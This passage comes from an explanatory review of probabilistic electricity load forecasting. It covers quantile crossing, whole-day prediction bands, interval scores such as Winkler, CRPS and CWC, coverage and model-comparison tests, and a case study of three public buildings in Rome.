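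On the last 30 percent of the data, the adaptive intervals covered 90 percent of loads, against a target of 95 percent, and 87 percent of net loads, against a target of 90 percent. A network with fixed equal-tailed levels and no updating covered 97 percent of loads and 90 percent of net loads, so it would have been the better choice for a user who needs the stated coverage. The adaptive intervals still had better Winkler scores (23.7 against 26.3 kW for load, 41.5 against 43.5 kW for net load) because they were narrower.

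### Why separately fitted quantiles cross

Suppose the fitted 0.90 quantile for a very hot afternoon is 44.1 GW and the fitted 0.95 quantile is 43.8 GW. Load would then have a 90 percent chance of staying below 44.1 GW and a 95 percent chance of staying below 43.8 GW, which is impossible. This fault is called quantile crossing. It can happen because the forecaster solves a separate minimisation for each level, with no constraint linking the solutions.

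Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, distinguish two causes of crossing. One is estimation error, which can make neighbouring quantiles cross even when the formula is right, especially where data are sparse. The other is a wrong formula, which may make the curves cross however much data there is. Straight lines with different slopes always cross somewhere, as the air-conditioning lines did at 10°C, but this matters only if they cross at temperatures that occur.

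The 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles are usually too far apart to cross. Crossing is mainly a problem when the levels are closely spaced. Uniejewski and Ziel (2025), in *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction*, used up to 201 levels for German load, wind and solar power, with a separate regression for each level and hour. Most of their levels are half a percentage point apart, and each regression uses about 364 days. Moving up one level therefore shifts fewer than two observations from above the fitted line to below it, which makes some crossing almost inevitable.

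### Sorting the quantiles

Uniejewski and Ziel remove crossings by sorting the fitted values for each day and hour. In the hot-afternoon example, 43.8 GW becomes the 0.90 quantile and 44.1 GW the 0.95 quantile. Chernozhukov and co-authors call this rearrangement and define it for the whole quantile curve. If many levels are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the fitted quantiles at those levels form a distribution. The quantiles of that distribution make up the rearranged curve, and they are always in order. On a fine, evenly spaced grid of levels, this procedure amounts to sorting the fitted values.

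Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that the rearranged curve is never further from the true one than the original, whether distance is measured by the average absolute error, the root-mean-square error or the largest error. Suppose the true quantiles for that afternoon are 44.0 and 44.6 GW. The absolute errors are 0.1 and 0.8 GW before sorting and 0.2 and 0.5 GW after it, so their total falls from 0.9 to 0.7 GW. The guarantee applies only to the curve as a whole, so individual quantiles can get worse, as the 0.90 quantile does here.

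Sorting the quantiles takes almost no computation, works with any model, and doesn't change quantiles that are already in order. But it can hide a bad model. Chernozhukov and colleagues regard crossing that persists in large samples as an obvious sign of a wrong formula, and recommend a more flexible one. A forecaster should therefore count the crossings before sorting.

### Models that keep quantiles in order

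Another remedy is to fit all the levels together, with constraints that keep each quantile at or above the one below it. Koenker and Ng developed such a method in 2005. It makes the linear programme much larger. If Ziel had fitted nine levels together, each programme would have had 414 coefficients instead of 46, plus eight ordering constraints for every day on which the order had to hold. The lines can still cross outside the range of inputs that the constraints cover. The constraints also link the levels, so a poorly estimated outer quantile can distort the estimates of its neighbours.

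A location-scale model avoids crossing through its form:

Q(τ | x) = m(x) + s(x)g(τ)

Here m(x) is the centre of the distribution, s(x) is its spread, and g(τ) is again the τ-quantile of the standardised error. As long as s(x) is positive, Q rises with τ because g does. However, the model requires the error distribution to have the same shape at all times, so it cannot represent load that is skewed upwards on hot afternoons and symmetric at night.

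Neural networks can avoid crossing without fixing the shape. The network outputs the lowest quantile and a series of gaps, made positive by a function such as the exponential. Adding the gaps one by one gives the higher quantiles in order for any input. But an error in the lowest quantile or an early gap carries over to every level above it unless later gaps compensate. Training is also no longer a linear programme, so a solver can't verify that the solution is optimal.

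Keeping quantiles in order does not make them accurate. *Multivariate Boosted Trees and Applications to Forecasting and Control* (2020) compares variants of a tree-based model. Smoothing the pinball loss reduced crossing considerably, and then refitting the quantiles made it negligible. But the smoothed version without refitting matched observed frequencies better, especially in the tails, while the refitted versions gave narrower distributions.

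### From a grid of quantiles to a distribution

Users often want the probability of passing a threshold, not the quantile at a chosen level. Kaur, Gibbs and Jordan (2026), in *Locally Adaptive Multi-Objective Learning*, needed the probability that hourly load at a US utility would exceed 150 MW, and had a set of quantile forecasts to work from. They joined neighbouring quantiles with straight lines. If q₁ and q₂ are the forecasts at levels τ₁ and τ₂, the probability that load is at most y, for y between q₁ and q₂, is

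F(y) = τ₁ + (τ₂ − τ₁)(y − q₁)/(q₂ − q₁)

If the 0.80 quantile is 146 MW and the 0.90 quantile is 156 MW, then F(150) = 0.80 + 0.10 × 4/10 = 0.84, so the chance of demand exceeding 150 MW is 16 percent. The formula fails if q₁ and q₂ are equal or in the wrong order, so the forecaster must correct any crossings first.

Linear interpolation treats all loads between two neighbouring quantiles as equally likely. The resulting error is small when the levels are close together but larger when they are far apart in a tail. For a normal distribution, interpolating between the 0.90 and 0.99 quantiles puts the 0.95 quantile 1.86 standard deviations above the mean instead of the correct 1.645.

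Interpolation is not possible beyond the outermost quantiles, so Kaur and colleagues set F to 0 below the lowest quantile and to 1 at and above the highest. This is harmless when the threshold lies well inside the grid, but it assigns zero probability to any load above the highest quantile.

The fitted quantiles do not determine the shape of the tail beyond the highest fitted level. For the forecast with a 0.95 quantile of 46 GW, suppose that loads above 46 GW exceed it by an exponentially distributed amount. The 0.99 quantile is then 46.8 GW if the average excess is 0.5 GW, and 49.2 GW if it is 2 GW. Both tails are consistent with the same quantiles up to 0.95. Fitting more extreme levels helps only within the range of the data. The outermost levels that Uniejewski and Ziel use, 1/728 and 727/728, are meant to represent the minimum and maximum over a 364-day window. Estimating quantiles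 beyond these levels requires an explicit model of the extreme tail.

### Hourly intervals and whole days

An operator who schedules a power station or a battery for a whole day may want limits that load will stay within all day. Hourly intervals do not provide them. If misses were independent from hour to hour, all 24 of the 90 percent intervals would contain the load on only 8 percent of days.

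Dependence between hours changes this figure a great deal. If the intervals in each six-hour block held or missed together, independently of the other blocks, all 24 would hold on 66 percent of days. If all 24 held or missed together, the figure would be 90 percent. These cases cannot be told apart by their hourly coverage, because the average number of misses per day is the same in all of them.

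Scenarios built from hourly quantiles can be misleading if they are read as limits for the whole day. *A hybrid model for day-ahead electricity price forecasting* (2023) uses the 0.05 quantile in every hour for its low load scenario and the 0.95 quantile for its high scenario. Each value is a one-in-twenty limit for its own hour. Load would stay above the 0.95 quantile all day on far fewer than one day in twenty, unless errors persist almost perfectly from hour to hour.

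The Bonferroni correction is a simple way to get whole-day limits by dividing the permitted 10 percent risk equally among the 24 hours, 0.42 percent each. The forecaster then uses the 0.0021 and 0.9979 quantiles for each hour. If these are correct, all 24 intervals hold on at least 90 percent of days, however the errors in different hours are related. With normal errors, the intervals are 1.74 times as wide as ordinary 90 percent intervals, which is wider than necessary when errors persist from hour to hour. The quantiles are also hard to estimate. Even in Ziel's ten years of data, demand would exceed each hour's upper limit on only about eight days. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2020) call the correction "often too crude to be useful" in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Daily Electricity Loads and Quantiles for Curve-to-Curve Regression*. Forecasters can instead simulate many complete load paths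 or forecast the whole day as a single object.

### Forecasting the day as one curve

Xu and colleagues treat the 48 half-hourly loads of a French day as a single curve. They predict it from the load curves of the previous day and the same day a week earlier, and from the day's own temperature curve. Singular value decomposition, a matrix technique, reduces the problem to about 16 standard shapes on average. Any day's load is then approximately the average curve plus a weighted sum of these shapes, and an ordinary regression predicts each weight.

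The probability enters through the errors in the weights. Let ε be the list of errors for one day and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how large the errors are and how they move together. The method accepts every ε for which

ε′Σ⁻¹ε ≤ C

and sets C so that 90 percent of days qualify. C comes either from a chi-squared distribution, which assumes normal errors, or from past errors. Each accepted ε corresponds to a complete load curve. The highest and lowest values among these curves at each half-hour form the band. Since the band contains all the accepted curves, it should hold for the whole day at least 90 percent of the time.

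The test covered 2019, with forecasts made at noon the day before and data going back to 2012. One competitor was the French utility EDF's generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a smooth curve for each input. The other two were seasonal autoregressions on the loads one, two and seven days earlier, one with temperature and one without. The target coverage was 90 percent for every method, but the competitors' intervals were for single half-hours.

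| Method | Whole days inside | Half-hours inside | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve method, normal errors, 20,000 simulated curves | 66.9% | 95.5% | 3,340 MW |
| Curve method, normal errors, 5,000 simulated curves | 56.3% | 94.3% | 3,128 MW |
| Curve method, past errors with resampling | 48.4% | 89.8% | 2,611 MW |
| GAM | 34.2% | 90.7% | 3,376 MW |
| Autoregression with temperature | 23.8% | 81.2% | 3,176 MW |
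| Autoregression without temperature | 23.8% | 82.3% | 4,065 MW |

The GAM result shows how much dependence between misses matters. If misses had been independent, half-hourly coverage of 90.7 percent would have meant that all 48 periods fell inside their intervals on fewer than 1 percent of days. The actual figure was 34 percent, which is what we would expect if each day had about 11 independent periods.

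The curve method's widest band contained the whole day's load on nearly twice as many days as the GAM's intervals did, at about the same average width. Part of the advantage comes from better point forecasts, whose average error was 1.10 percent of load against 1.36 percent for the GAM. But none of the curve method's bands came near the intended 90 percent coverage. Xu and colleagues suggest that the samples were too small, since they fitted separate models for 35 combinations of day type and season, each using 24 to 284 past days. Their simulations support this explanation. With six shapes and normal errors, whole-day coverage was 85 percent for 100 training days and 91 percent for 400. The French models had to estimate more shapes, often from fewer days.

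The number of simulated curves also affects the band's actual coverage. A computer can draw only some of the acceptable curves, and the band widens whenever a new one goes beyond the earlier ones. Going from 5,000 to 20,000 curves raised whole-day coverage by more than ten percentage points.

Even 67 percent is probably optimistic for daily use. Xu and colleagues used measured temperatures instead of forecasts and left out public holidays, the days on either side of them and the Christmas period, when load is hardest to predict.

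## Scoring interval forecasts on held-out data

In a sound test, the model has only the information a control room would have when it issues the forecast, and it must forecast every hour that follows. The test by Xu and colleagues does not meet this standard.

### Setting up the test

The test data must come later than the training data. If a forecaster picks test hours at random instead, the model may be trained on the load at 14:00 and 16:00 and then tested on 15:00 of the same day. Because errors persist from one hour to the next, the two neighbouring hours make 15:00 much easier to predict. The test period should also cover at least a full year, since a test from April to September includes no winter evenings.

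Within the test period, forecasters usually use a rolling origin, where the origin is the time a forecast is issued. At each origin, they fit the model to earlier data, forecast the load for, say, the next day, and compare it with the actual load. Then they move the origin forward by a day and repeat. Some keep all past data at each step, while others drop the oldest day whenever they add a new one.

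Maciejowska, Nowotarski and Weron (2014), in *Probabilistic forecasting of electricity spot prices using Factor Quantile Regression Averaging*, took the second approach with British electricity prices, which raise the same testing problems as load. Each day, they refitted 32 price models to the previous 365 days. They then used a quantile regression, fitted to the models' point forecasts and the actual prices from the previous 184 days, to produce intervals. The test covered all 48 half-hours on each of the 366 days of 2012. The forecasts used to fit the quantile regression were for days outside the price models' training data. Using the models' fit to their training data instead would have understated the errors and made the intervals too narrow.

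Future information can also get into a test in less obvious ways. A forecaster who tries twenty sets of inputs and reports the one with the best test score has in effect trained on the test data. Using load figures that the grid operator revised a month later gives the model information that was not available on the day. Repairing a faulty meter reading can also leak information if the forecaster interpolates between the readings before and after the gap.

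Testing a model with measured temperatures is probably the most tempting shortcut, because archives of past weather are easier to find than archives of past weather forecasts, but it overstates the coverage the intervals will have in daily use. Suppose load rises by 0.8 GW per degree and scatters around that line with a standard deviation of 1 GW. In a test with measured temperatures, an interval of ±1.645 GW covers 90 percent of loads. In daily use, the model has to rely on temperature forecasts. If their errors have a standard deviation of 1°C, the standard deviation of the load error is √(1² + 0.8²) = 1.28 GW, and the same interval covers only 80 percent of loads. The remedy is to train and test the model on archived temperature forecasts, as they stood when the load forecast would have been issued.

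### Coverage and normalised width

Empirical coverage, the share of held-out loads that fall inside their intervals, should be close to the confidence level. Engineering papers often call this share the prediction interval coverage probability (PICP). If coverage is too low, loads fall outside the intervals more often than the operator planned for, and if it is too high, the operator usually pays for unneeded reserve.

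Coverage alone is easy to manipulate. A forecaster could issue an interval of 0 to 1,000 GW for nine hours out of ten and an interval of 45 to 45 GW for the tenth. Coverage would be about 90 percent, although the forecaster knows nothing about load. Test reports therefore usually give the width as well, often as the normalised average width:

(average interval width) / R

where R is the difference between the highest and lowest observed load. If load ranged from 30 to 60 GW and the intervals were 7 GW wide on average, the normalised width is 0.23. Dividing by R removes the units, but it also makes the result depend on two extreme observations. One faulty reading of 90 GW would double R and halve the normalised width without any change in the forecasts.

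Some studies also check whether interval width varies. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the widths divided by their mean, as a simple measure of how much the intervals adapt. A fixed error band scores zero, but a high score isn't necessarily good, since the forecaster with the 1,000 GW intervals would score 0.33.

Coverage and width together do not measure how far the misses fell outside the interval, and they do not determine whether a narrow interval with 87 percent coverage is better than a wider one with 90 percent.

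### The Winkler score

Robert Winkler proposed the Winkler score in 1972. For an interval with nominal coverage 1 − α, the score is the interval's width plus a penalty of 2/α times the distance by which the load falls outside it.

If a 90 percent interval runs from 40 to 50 GW, any load inside it gives a score of 10, the interval's width. Each GW outside the interval adds 2/α to the score, which is 20 because α is 0.1 for a 90 percent interval. A load of 52 GW is 2 GW too high, so the score is 10 + 20 × 2 = 50. A load of 60 GW would give 210. The forecaster averages the scores over all held-out hours.

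With the multiplier 2/α, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the limits they believe are correct. Suppose a forecaster raises the upper limit by a small amount. The width grows by that amount in every hour, while the penalty shrinks by 2/α times that amount in the hours when load exceeds the limit. The two effects balance when the chance of exceeding the limit is α/2. The same argument applies to the lower limit, so the equal-tailed interval has the lowest expected score. Statisticians call a score proper if a correct forecast always gets the best expected value.

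The Winkler score is also a rescaled sum of two pinball losses, one for each limit. Let the limits be l, at level α/2, and u, at level 1 − α/2. When the load y is inside the interval, the two losses add up to

(α/2)(y − l) + (α/2)(u − y) = (α/2)(u − l)

and multiplying by 2/α gives the width. When the load is above the interval, the sum is

(α/2)(y − l) + (1 − α/2)(y − u) = (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u)

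and multiplying by 2/α gives the width plus the penalty. In the example, the lower limit has a loss of 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 and the upper limit 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. Their sum is 2.5, and 20 × 2.5 = 50. A forecaster who wants to know which limit is at fault can report the two losses separately.

The British price study shows how the score combines interval width and misses. It compares three methods: an autoregression with normal errors, quantile regression on the point forecasts of five models, and quantile regression on one factor extracted from all 32 models.

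| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width (£/MWh) | Average Winkler score (£/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 83.8% | 16.04 | 27.66 |
| Quantile regression, five models | 85.1% | 15.94 | 25.40 |
| Quantile regression, one factor | 86.8% | 16.91 | 25.11 |

The one-factor method has the widest intervals but the best score. Subtracting the width from the score leaves an average penalty of £8.20, against £9.46 for the five-model method and £11.62 for the autoregression, so the lower penalty more than offsets the extra width. For 50 percent intervals, the five-model method is the better of the two quantile regressions, with a score of 13.72 against 14.04 for the one-factor method. A forecaster should therefore score intervals at the confidence level the user needs.

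*Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) recommends proper scores such as the Winkler score for data that are not exchangeable, meaning that their order matters, as it does for load. A single infinitely wide interval would make a method's average score infinite, so the paper leaves such intervals out of the average and reports their share separately.

The score is in the units of load and depends on α, so scores aren't comparable between a country and a feeder, or between an 80 percent interval and a 95 percent one. Haben and colleagues describe a further problem, a "double-penalty effect", in forecasts for single households. If the forecast puts the evening peak at 18:00 and it arrives at 19:00, the forecast is wrong in both hours, while a flat forecast with no peak is wrong in only one. They expect the effect to extend to small feeders, though nobody had investigated this at the time. They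 were writing about measures of point forecast error, but pinball loss also compares forecast and load hour by hour, so it probably has the same weakness.

### The continuous ranked probability score

When the forecast is a whole distribution, the usual score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(z) is the forecast probability that load is at most z, and y is the actual load, then

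CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz

The term 1{z ≥ y} is 0 when z is below the actual load y and 1 otherwise, which is the distribution a perfect forecaster would have issued. The CRPS is small when F rises steeply near y.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels. A forecaster who has quantile forecasts at the 99 levels from 0.01 to 0.99 can therefore approximate the score closely by doubling their average pinball loss.

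For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the integral has a closed form. With s = (y − μ)/σ,

CRPS = σ[s(2Φ(s) − 1) + 2φ(s) − 1/√π]

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and φ its density. A normal forecast with a 90 percent interval of 40 to 50 GW has a mean of 45 GW and a standard deviation of 3.04 GW. If the load is 52 GW, the CRPS is 5.3 GW. For a single-value forecast the CRPS is simply the absolute error, which would be 7 GW here, so forecasters can use it to compare point forecasts with probabilistic ones.

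The CRPS weights all quantile levels equally, so the extremes hardly affect it. De Vilmarest and colleagues, for example, tested a more flexible spread on French load, and it helped mainly at the extremes. An operator who relies on a 98 percent interval but looks only at the CRPS would miss most of that gain.

### The trouble with coverage-width criteria

Many engineering studies combine coverage and width in a formula of their own. The best known is the coverage width-based criterion (CWC) of Khosravi and co-authors, who used it for load, prices and wind power. If W is the average width, which they normalise, and C is the empirical coverage,

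CWC = W if C is at least 1 − α

CWC = W(1 + exp(η(1 − α − C))) if C is lower

Lower values are supposed to be better. The constant η sets the severity of the penalty, and its inventors suggested 50.

Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of “Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts”*, showed by example that the CWC is not proper. They took a random quantity between 0 and 1 that is usually close to one of the two ends. The correct 90 percent interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983, and its CWC is its width, 0.966. They compared it with a forecaster who, at random, issues the full range from 0 to 1 nine times out of ten and a zero-width interval at 0.5 the tenth time. These useless intervals also have 90 percent coverage, and their average width is 0.9, so the CWC ranks them above the correct ones. The Winkler score ranks the correct intervals first. Its expected value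 is 0.98 for them and 1.65 for the useless ones, because the zero-width intervals are usually far from the outcome.

The formula has other problems. Because it multiplies the penalty by the width, a forecaster who issues only zero-width intervals gets a CWC of zero, the best possible value, even with no coverage. The penalty also jumps as soon as coverage falls below 90 percent. With η at 50, the CWC equals the width at 90 percent coverage, 2.6 times the width at 89 percent and 13 times at 85 percent. Even a correct model will by chance fall slightly below 90 percent in nearly half of all tests, which more than doubles its CWC.

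*Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method* (2019), a study of wind power forecasts, gives another example. Two sets of intervals had similar coverage, but the much narrower set had a CWC of 1.212 and the wider set 0.300. The study therefore proposed a revised criterion.

Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) found evidence in favour of the CWC in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*. They compared 13 measures on 26 real and synthetic datasets by how consistently the measures ranked the same forecasts, and named the CWC as one of the two most dependable. This is useful for ordinary forecasts, but it doesn't answer Pinson and Tastu's objection that a forecaster can improve the CWC by making the intervals worse. The danger is greatest when developers tune a model to minimise the criterion, as Khosravi and co-authors did.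 Wibbeke and colleagues also found that measures often contradict each other, and warn that researchers could pick whichever one makes their method look best. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the score before the test.

### How precisely a test measures coverage

Empirical coverage is an estimate. If a model's true coverage is p and misses are independent, the standard error of coverage over n hours is

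√(p(1 − p)/n)

For 1,000 hours at 90 percent, the standard error of the observed coverage is √(0.9 × 0.1/1,000) = 0.0095, or about 0.95 percentage points. An observed coverage of 89 percent is therefore consistent with a correct model, while 82 percent is more than eight standard errors too low. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* counts intervals as valid only if empirical coverage is at least the nominal level, a requirement that a perfectly calibrated model would fail in almost half of all tests.

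Scoring intervals at high confidence levels takes more held-out data. At the 99 percent level, a correct model should miss about ten of 1,000 hours, with a standard error of about three. A model with a true miss rate of 1.5 percent should miss about fifteen, so it would often be hard to tell from a correct one.

Misses in hourly data are not independent, so the real standard error is larger. If the correlation between misses is ρ for neighbouring hours and falls off geometrically after that, the standard error grows by a factor of about

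√((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

For a 90% interval tested on 1,000 hours, the standard error of the measured coverage is 0.95 percentage points if misses are independent. If the correlation between misses is ρ = 0.5 for consecutive hours and decays geometrically, the standard error rises to 1.64 points, the same as for about 333 independent hours. For example, an unforecast heatwave can cause a dozen misses in a row, but together they provide only about as much evidence about coverage as one bad day.

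### The Kupiec and Christoffersen tests

Paul Kupiec proposed a formal test of coverage in 1995 for banks' forecasts of their trading losses, and it works equally well for load intervals. Let x be the number of misses in n hours and m = x/n the observed miss rate. The test statistic is

LR = 2[x ln(m/α) + (n − x) ln((1 − m)/(1 − α))]

The likelihood ratio statistic, LR, is zero if the observed miss rate is exactly α. If the model is correct and misses are independent, LR exceeds 3.84 in about 5 percent of tests. With 90 percent intervals for 1,000 hours, a model passes if it has from 82 to 119 misses. With 120 misses, LR is 4.2, and the forecaster rejects the model at the 5 percent level.

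The independence assumption matters here too. If ρ is 0.5, a perfectly calibrated model would fail the test about 25% of the time instead of 5%.

The Kupiec test does not account for the order of the misses. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most of the literature tested only overall coverage and implicitly assumed that the spread of errors never changes. Christoffersen's test compares the miss rate after a miss with the miss rate after a hit. Suppose a miss follows 55 of 100 misses and 45 of 900 hits. Overall coverage is exactly 90 percent, so the Kupiec statistic is zero. But the miss rate is 55 percent after a miss and 5 percent after a hit, and the independence statistic is about 155, again against a threshold of 3.84. The sum of the two statistics tests coverage and independence together, with a threshold of 5.99.

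Clustered misses are a fault in hour-ahead forecasts, because the forecaster knows about the last miss and could have widened or shifted the next interval. They are not necessarily a fault in day-ahead forecasts, because the forecaster issues all of the next day's intervals together and cannot react to a miss at 14:00 before issuing the interval for 15:00. Maciejowska and colleagues therefore tested each of the 48 half-hours separately, comparing misses one, two and seven days apart. For load, even a one-day gap can be too short. An operator who forecasts tomorrow's 18:00 load at noon does not yet know whether today's 18:00 load will fall within its interval, so a fair test would compare misses at least two days apart.

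With 90 percent intervals, the one-factor method passed the coverage test at the 5 percent level for 27 of the 48 half-hours, and the other two methods passed for fewer than half. A correct model would fail about 2.4 of 48 such tests by chance, so chance is unlikely to explain the one-factor method's 21 failures. Maciejowska and colleagues think the low coverage was probably due to prices being more volatile in the test year than in the training period.

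The spread of electricity load follows a regular cycle over the day. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, found Christoffersen's approach inappropriate for data with such a cycle. They proposed a modified version and a test based on regression. In a regression test, the forecaster tries to predict misses from information available in advance, such as the hour, the season or the temperature forecast. If the intervals are correct, none of this information should help.

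A simpler check is to tabulate coverage by hour and season, which would have exposed the fixed error band that was too narrow at 1 p.m. and too wide at 11 p.m. The table should also separate misses above the interval from misses below it. A 90 percent interval with 2 percent of loads below it and 8 percent above has the correct overall coverage, but shortages are more common than the operator expects.

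Coverage estimates become less precise as the data are split into more cells. With a year of data, each hour of the day has 365 observations, and its estimated coverage has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. Splitting each hour by season leaves about 91 observations per cell and raises the standard error to 3.1 points. Of the 96 cells, four or five can be expected to fall more than two standard errors from 90 percent even if the model is perfect.

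### Testing whether one model is better

Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, note that meteorologists developed much of the methodology for ranking forecasters, with a related strand of work in econometrics. The econometricians Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano contributed the usual test for comparing two models in 1995. Let dₜ be the score of model A minus the score of model B at time t, using any of the scores above. The statistic is

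DM = (average of dₜ) / (standard error of that average)

If the models are equally good on average, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level. Because both models are scored on the same hours, the test removes much of the variation from some hours being harder to forecast than others.

The standard error must allow for correlation between successive differences. Suppose B's average Winkler score is 12 MW lower than A's over a year, and the hourly differences have a standard deviation of 400 MW. Treating all 8,760 hours as independent gives a standard error of 4.3 MW and a DM of 2.8. But if the daily averages of the differences have a standard deviation of 150 MW, the standard error from 365 days is 7.9 MW and DM falls to 1.5. If the differences persist from one day to the next, the standard error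 must also include the covariances between days, which usually lowers DM further.

A significant result means the difference in this test period was probably not luck. It doesn't show that the difference is large enough to matter or will last when demand changes.

### Three public buildings in Rome

Perna, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast of Electric Power Consumed by Public Buildings*, applied several of these measures to forecasts for a care home (rated power 200 kW), a biomedical research centre (1,440 kW) and a polyclinic (5,500 kW) on one university campus. The data are hourly loads for 312 weeks, from January 2017 to December 2022. They trained the models on the first 80 percent and tested them on the last 63 weeks, from October 2021, without refitting. Every hour during the test, they forecast 99 quantiles for each of the next 24 hours and sorted them to remove crossings.

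They compared two kinds of linear quantile regression. The univariate model forecasts each building's load from its load at the forecast origin, its load about one and two days before the target hour and, for most hours, the outdoor temperature. The multivariate model first forecasts quantiles for each building from the previous loads of all three buildings, then uses 11 of these quantiles per building as inputs to a second regression. The two stages have separate training periods, for the same reason as in the British price study.

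| Building, working days | Model | Average pinball loss (% of rated power) | Coverage of 80% interval | Normalised width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care home | Univariate | 1.10 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Care home | Multivariate | 1.33 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Research centre | Univariate | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Research centre | Multivariate | 1.15 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Polyclinic | Univariate | 1.51 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
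| Polyclinic | Multivariate | 1.78 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

Perna and colleagues summarise the pinball loss as 1 to 1.8 percent of rated power. It would be a higher percentage of actual average load. Both models beat a forecast that repeats the last observed load, but that is a weak benchmark for a building with a daily cycle. Repeating the load from the same hour a week earlier would have been a harder benchmark to beat.

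The study reports coverage of 0.78 to 0.89 for the univariate model's 80 percent intervals, though the highest figure for a single building is 0.86. The 0.89 is for the three buildings' total load, whose interval was calculated by adding the buildings' quantiles. This method makes the interval too wide unless all three loads rise and fall together. On non-working days, the univariate model's coverage was 0.81 for every building. The multivariate model's coverage was much lower on working days, at only 0.65 for the care home.

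The test contains 7,560 working hours, but neighbouring hours are correlated and each hour appears in 24 overlapping forecasts. A more cautious approach is to count each of the 315 working days as a single observation, which gives a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. With that standard error, the care home's coverage of 0.78 is consistent with correct 80 percent intervals, but the polyclinic's 0.86 and all three of the multivariate model's working-day figures are not.

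Which model is better for the polyclinic depends on the measure. The univariate model has the lower pinball loss, 83 kW against 98 kW. Its coverage is six points too high, while the multivariate model's is six points too low, and the multivariate intervals are slightly narrower. Perna and colleagues conclude that the multivariate model is slightly better on coverage and width for this building, and suggest that it may suit irregular loads.

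The univariate model would almost certainly have the better Winkler score, which the study does not report. For an 80 percent interval, the score multiplies the size of each miss by 2/α, which is 10. The multivariate intervals are narrower by about 0.01 of the load range but miss in an extra 12 percent of hours. If misses are equally large for both models, the multivariate model scores better only if the average miss is less than 0.01/(10 × 0.12), or 0.8 percent of the range. Allowing for rounding in the published widths raises this limit to 1.7 percent, which is still implausibly small for intervals that span 16 percent of the range. The univariate model would also have the better CWC, but by an unreasonably large margin. With η at 50, the CWC would be 0.17 for the univariate model and 3.4 for the multivariate model, although both miss the target coverage by six points.

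The comparison doesn't settle which method is better, because the two models had different information. The multivariate model used neither the temperature nor the load at the forecast origin, and that load is especially valuable for forecasting the first few hours. The univariate model probably had an unfair advantage. Perna and colleagues took their weather data from NASA's POWER archive and mention no archived forecasts, so the model seems to have used the actual temperature at the hour it was forecasting. The published formulas for the care home and polyclinic on non-working days also include the load 23 hours before the target hour. For a forecast made 24 hours ahead, that load occurs an hour after the forecast is made.

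Interval quality and pinball loss also favor different forecasts for the total load of the three buildings. On working days, forecasting the total directly gave coverage of 0.86 and a width of 0.15, while adding up the separate forecasts gave 0.89 and 0.16. The direct forecast is better on both measures, but its pinball loss is higher, at 89.5 kW against 88.6 kW. Pinball loss here averages all 99 levels, so a forecast with slightly worse central quantiles can have a higher loss even if its 80 percent interval is better. The difference in loss is also only 1 percent, and without a Diebold–Mariano test it is unclear whether it is more than chance.

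## Accuracy of the main quantile models

Both models that Perna and colleagues tested in Rome were linear. Many other quantile models for load keep the pinball loss but replace the linear formula with a sum of curves, a set of decision trees or a neural network. Quantile regression averaging keeps the linear formula but uses other models' forecasts in place of the usual inputs.

### Boosted additive models and trees

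An additive quantile model gives each input its own curve and adds the curves up. For each level τ,

Q(τ | x) = a₀ + a₁(x₁) + a₂(x₂) + … + aₚ(xₚ)

With a linear model, the forecaster has to decide where the effect of temperature bends, for example at 18°C. An additive model finds the bend from the data, and the forecaster can still plot each curve to check that it makes sense.

Ben Taieb, Huser and colleagues, in *Forecasting Uncertainty in Electricity Smart Meter Data by Boosting Additive Quantile Regression*, fit the curves by boosting, which builds them up from many small corrections:

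1. Start with the same value for every hour, the τ-quantile of all past loads.
2. Give each past hour the number τ if its load is at or above the current fit, and τ − 1 if it is below.
3. For each input separately, fit a line or smooth curve to these numbers, and keep only the one that fits best.
4. Add a fraction of it (0.3 in their study) to the current fit and return to step 2.

Suppose that τ is 0.95 and 15 percent of loads on very hot afternoons exceed the current fit. Each load above the fit is assigned 0.95 and each load below it −0.05, so the average for those hours is 0.95 × 0.15 − 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.10, and the next correction tends to raise the fit in hot weather. Where 5 percent of loads exceed the fit, the average is zero and no correction is needed. More rounds make the model follow the training data more closely. Ben Taieb and colleagues allowed up to 200 rounds and chose the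 number using held-out data. The model leaves out inputs that are never selected in step 3.

The method only adds the separate effects of each variable, so it cannot capture interactions between them. For example, a temperature curve plus an hour curve cannot represent a heatwave that raises load by 8 GW at 17:00 but by 2 GW at 04:00. The forecaster can add a joint surface for temperature and hour, or fit a separate model for each hour, as Ziel did for New England.

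Boosted trees solve this problem by using a small decision tree for each correction. A tree can split the data by temperature and then by hour, so it captures such interactions without anyone having to specify them. But its forecast is constant beyond the outermost split. At 41°C it forecasts the same load as on the hottest days in the training data, while a linear model would at least continue the upward trend.

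### Quantile regression forests

In a quantile regression forest, such as the one Zhang, Quan and Srinivasan used, each tree divides its weight equally among the past hours in the same group as the new hour, and the forest averages these weights over all trees. The τ-quantile is the lowest past load at which the cumulative weight reaches τ.

The forest handles interactions and skewed distributions without a formula, but its estimates of extreme quantiles are less reliable. If 100 past hours share the weight equally, the 0.95 quantile is the sixth-highest of their loads and the 0.99 quantile is the second-highest, so one unusual evening can change the 0.99 quantile a lot. The standard forest also chooses splits that separate high average loads from low ones, so it can overlook an input that changes the spread of load but not its average.

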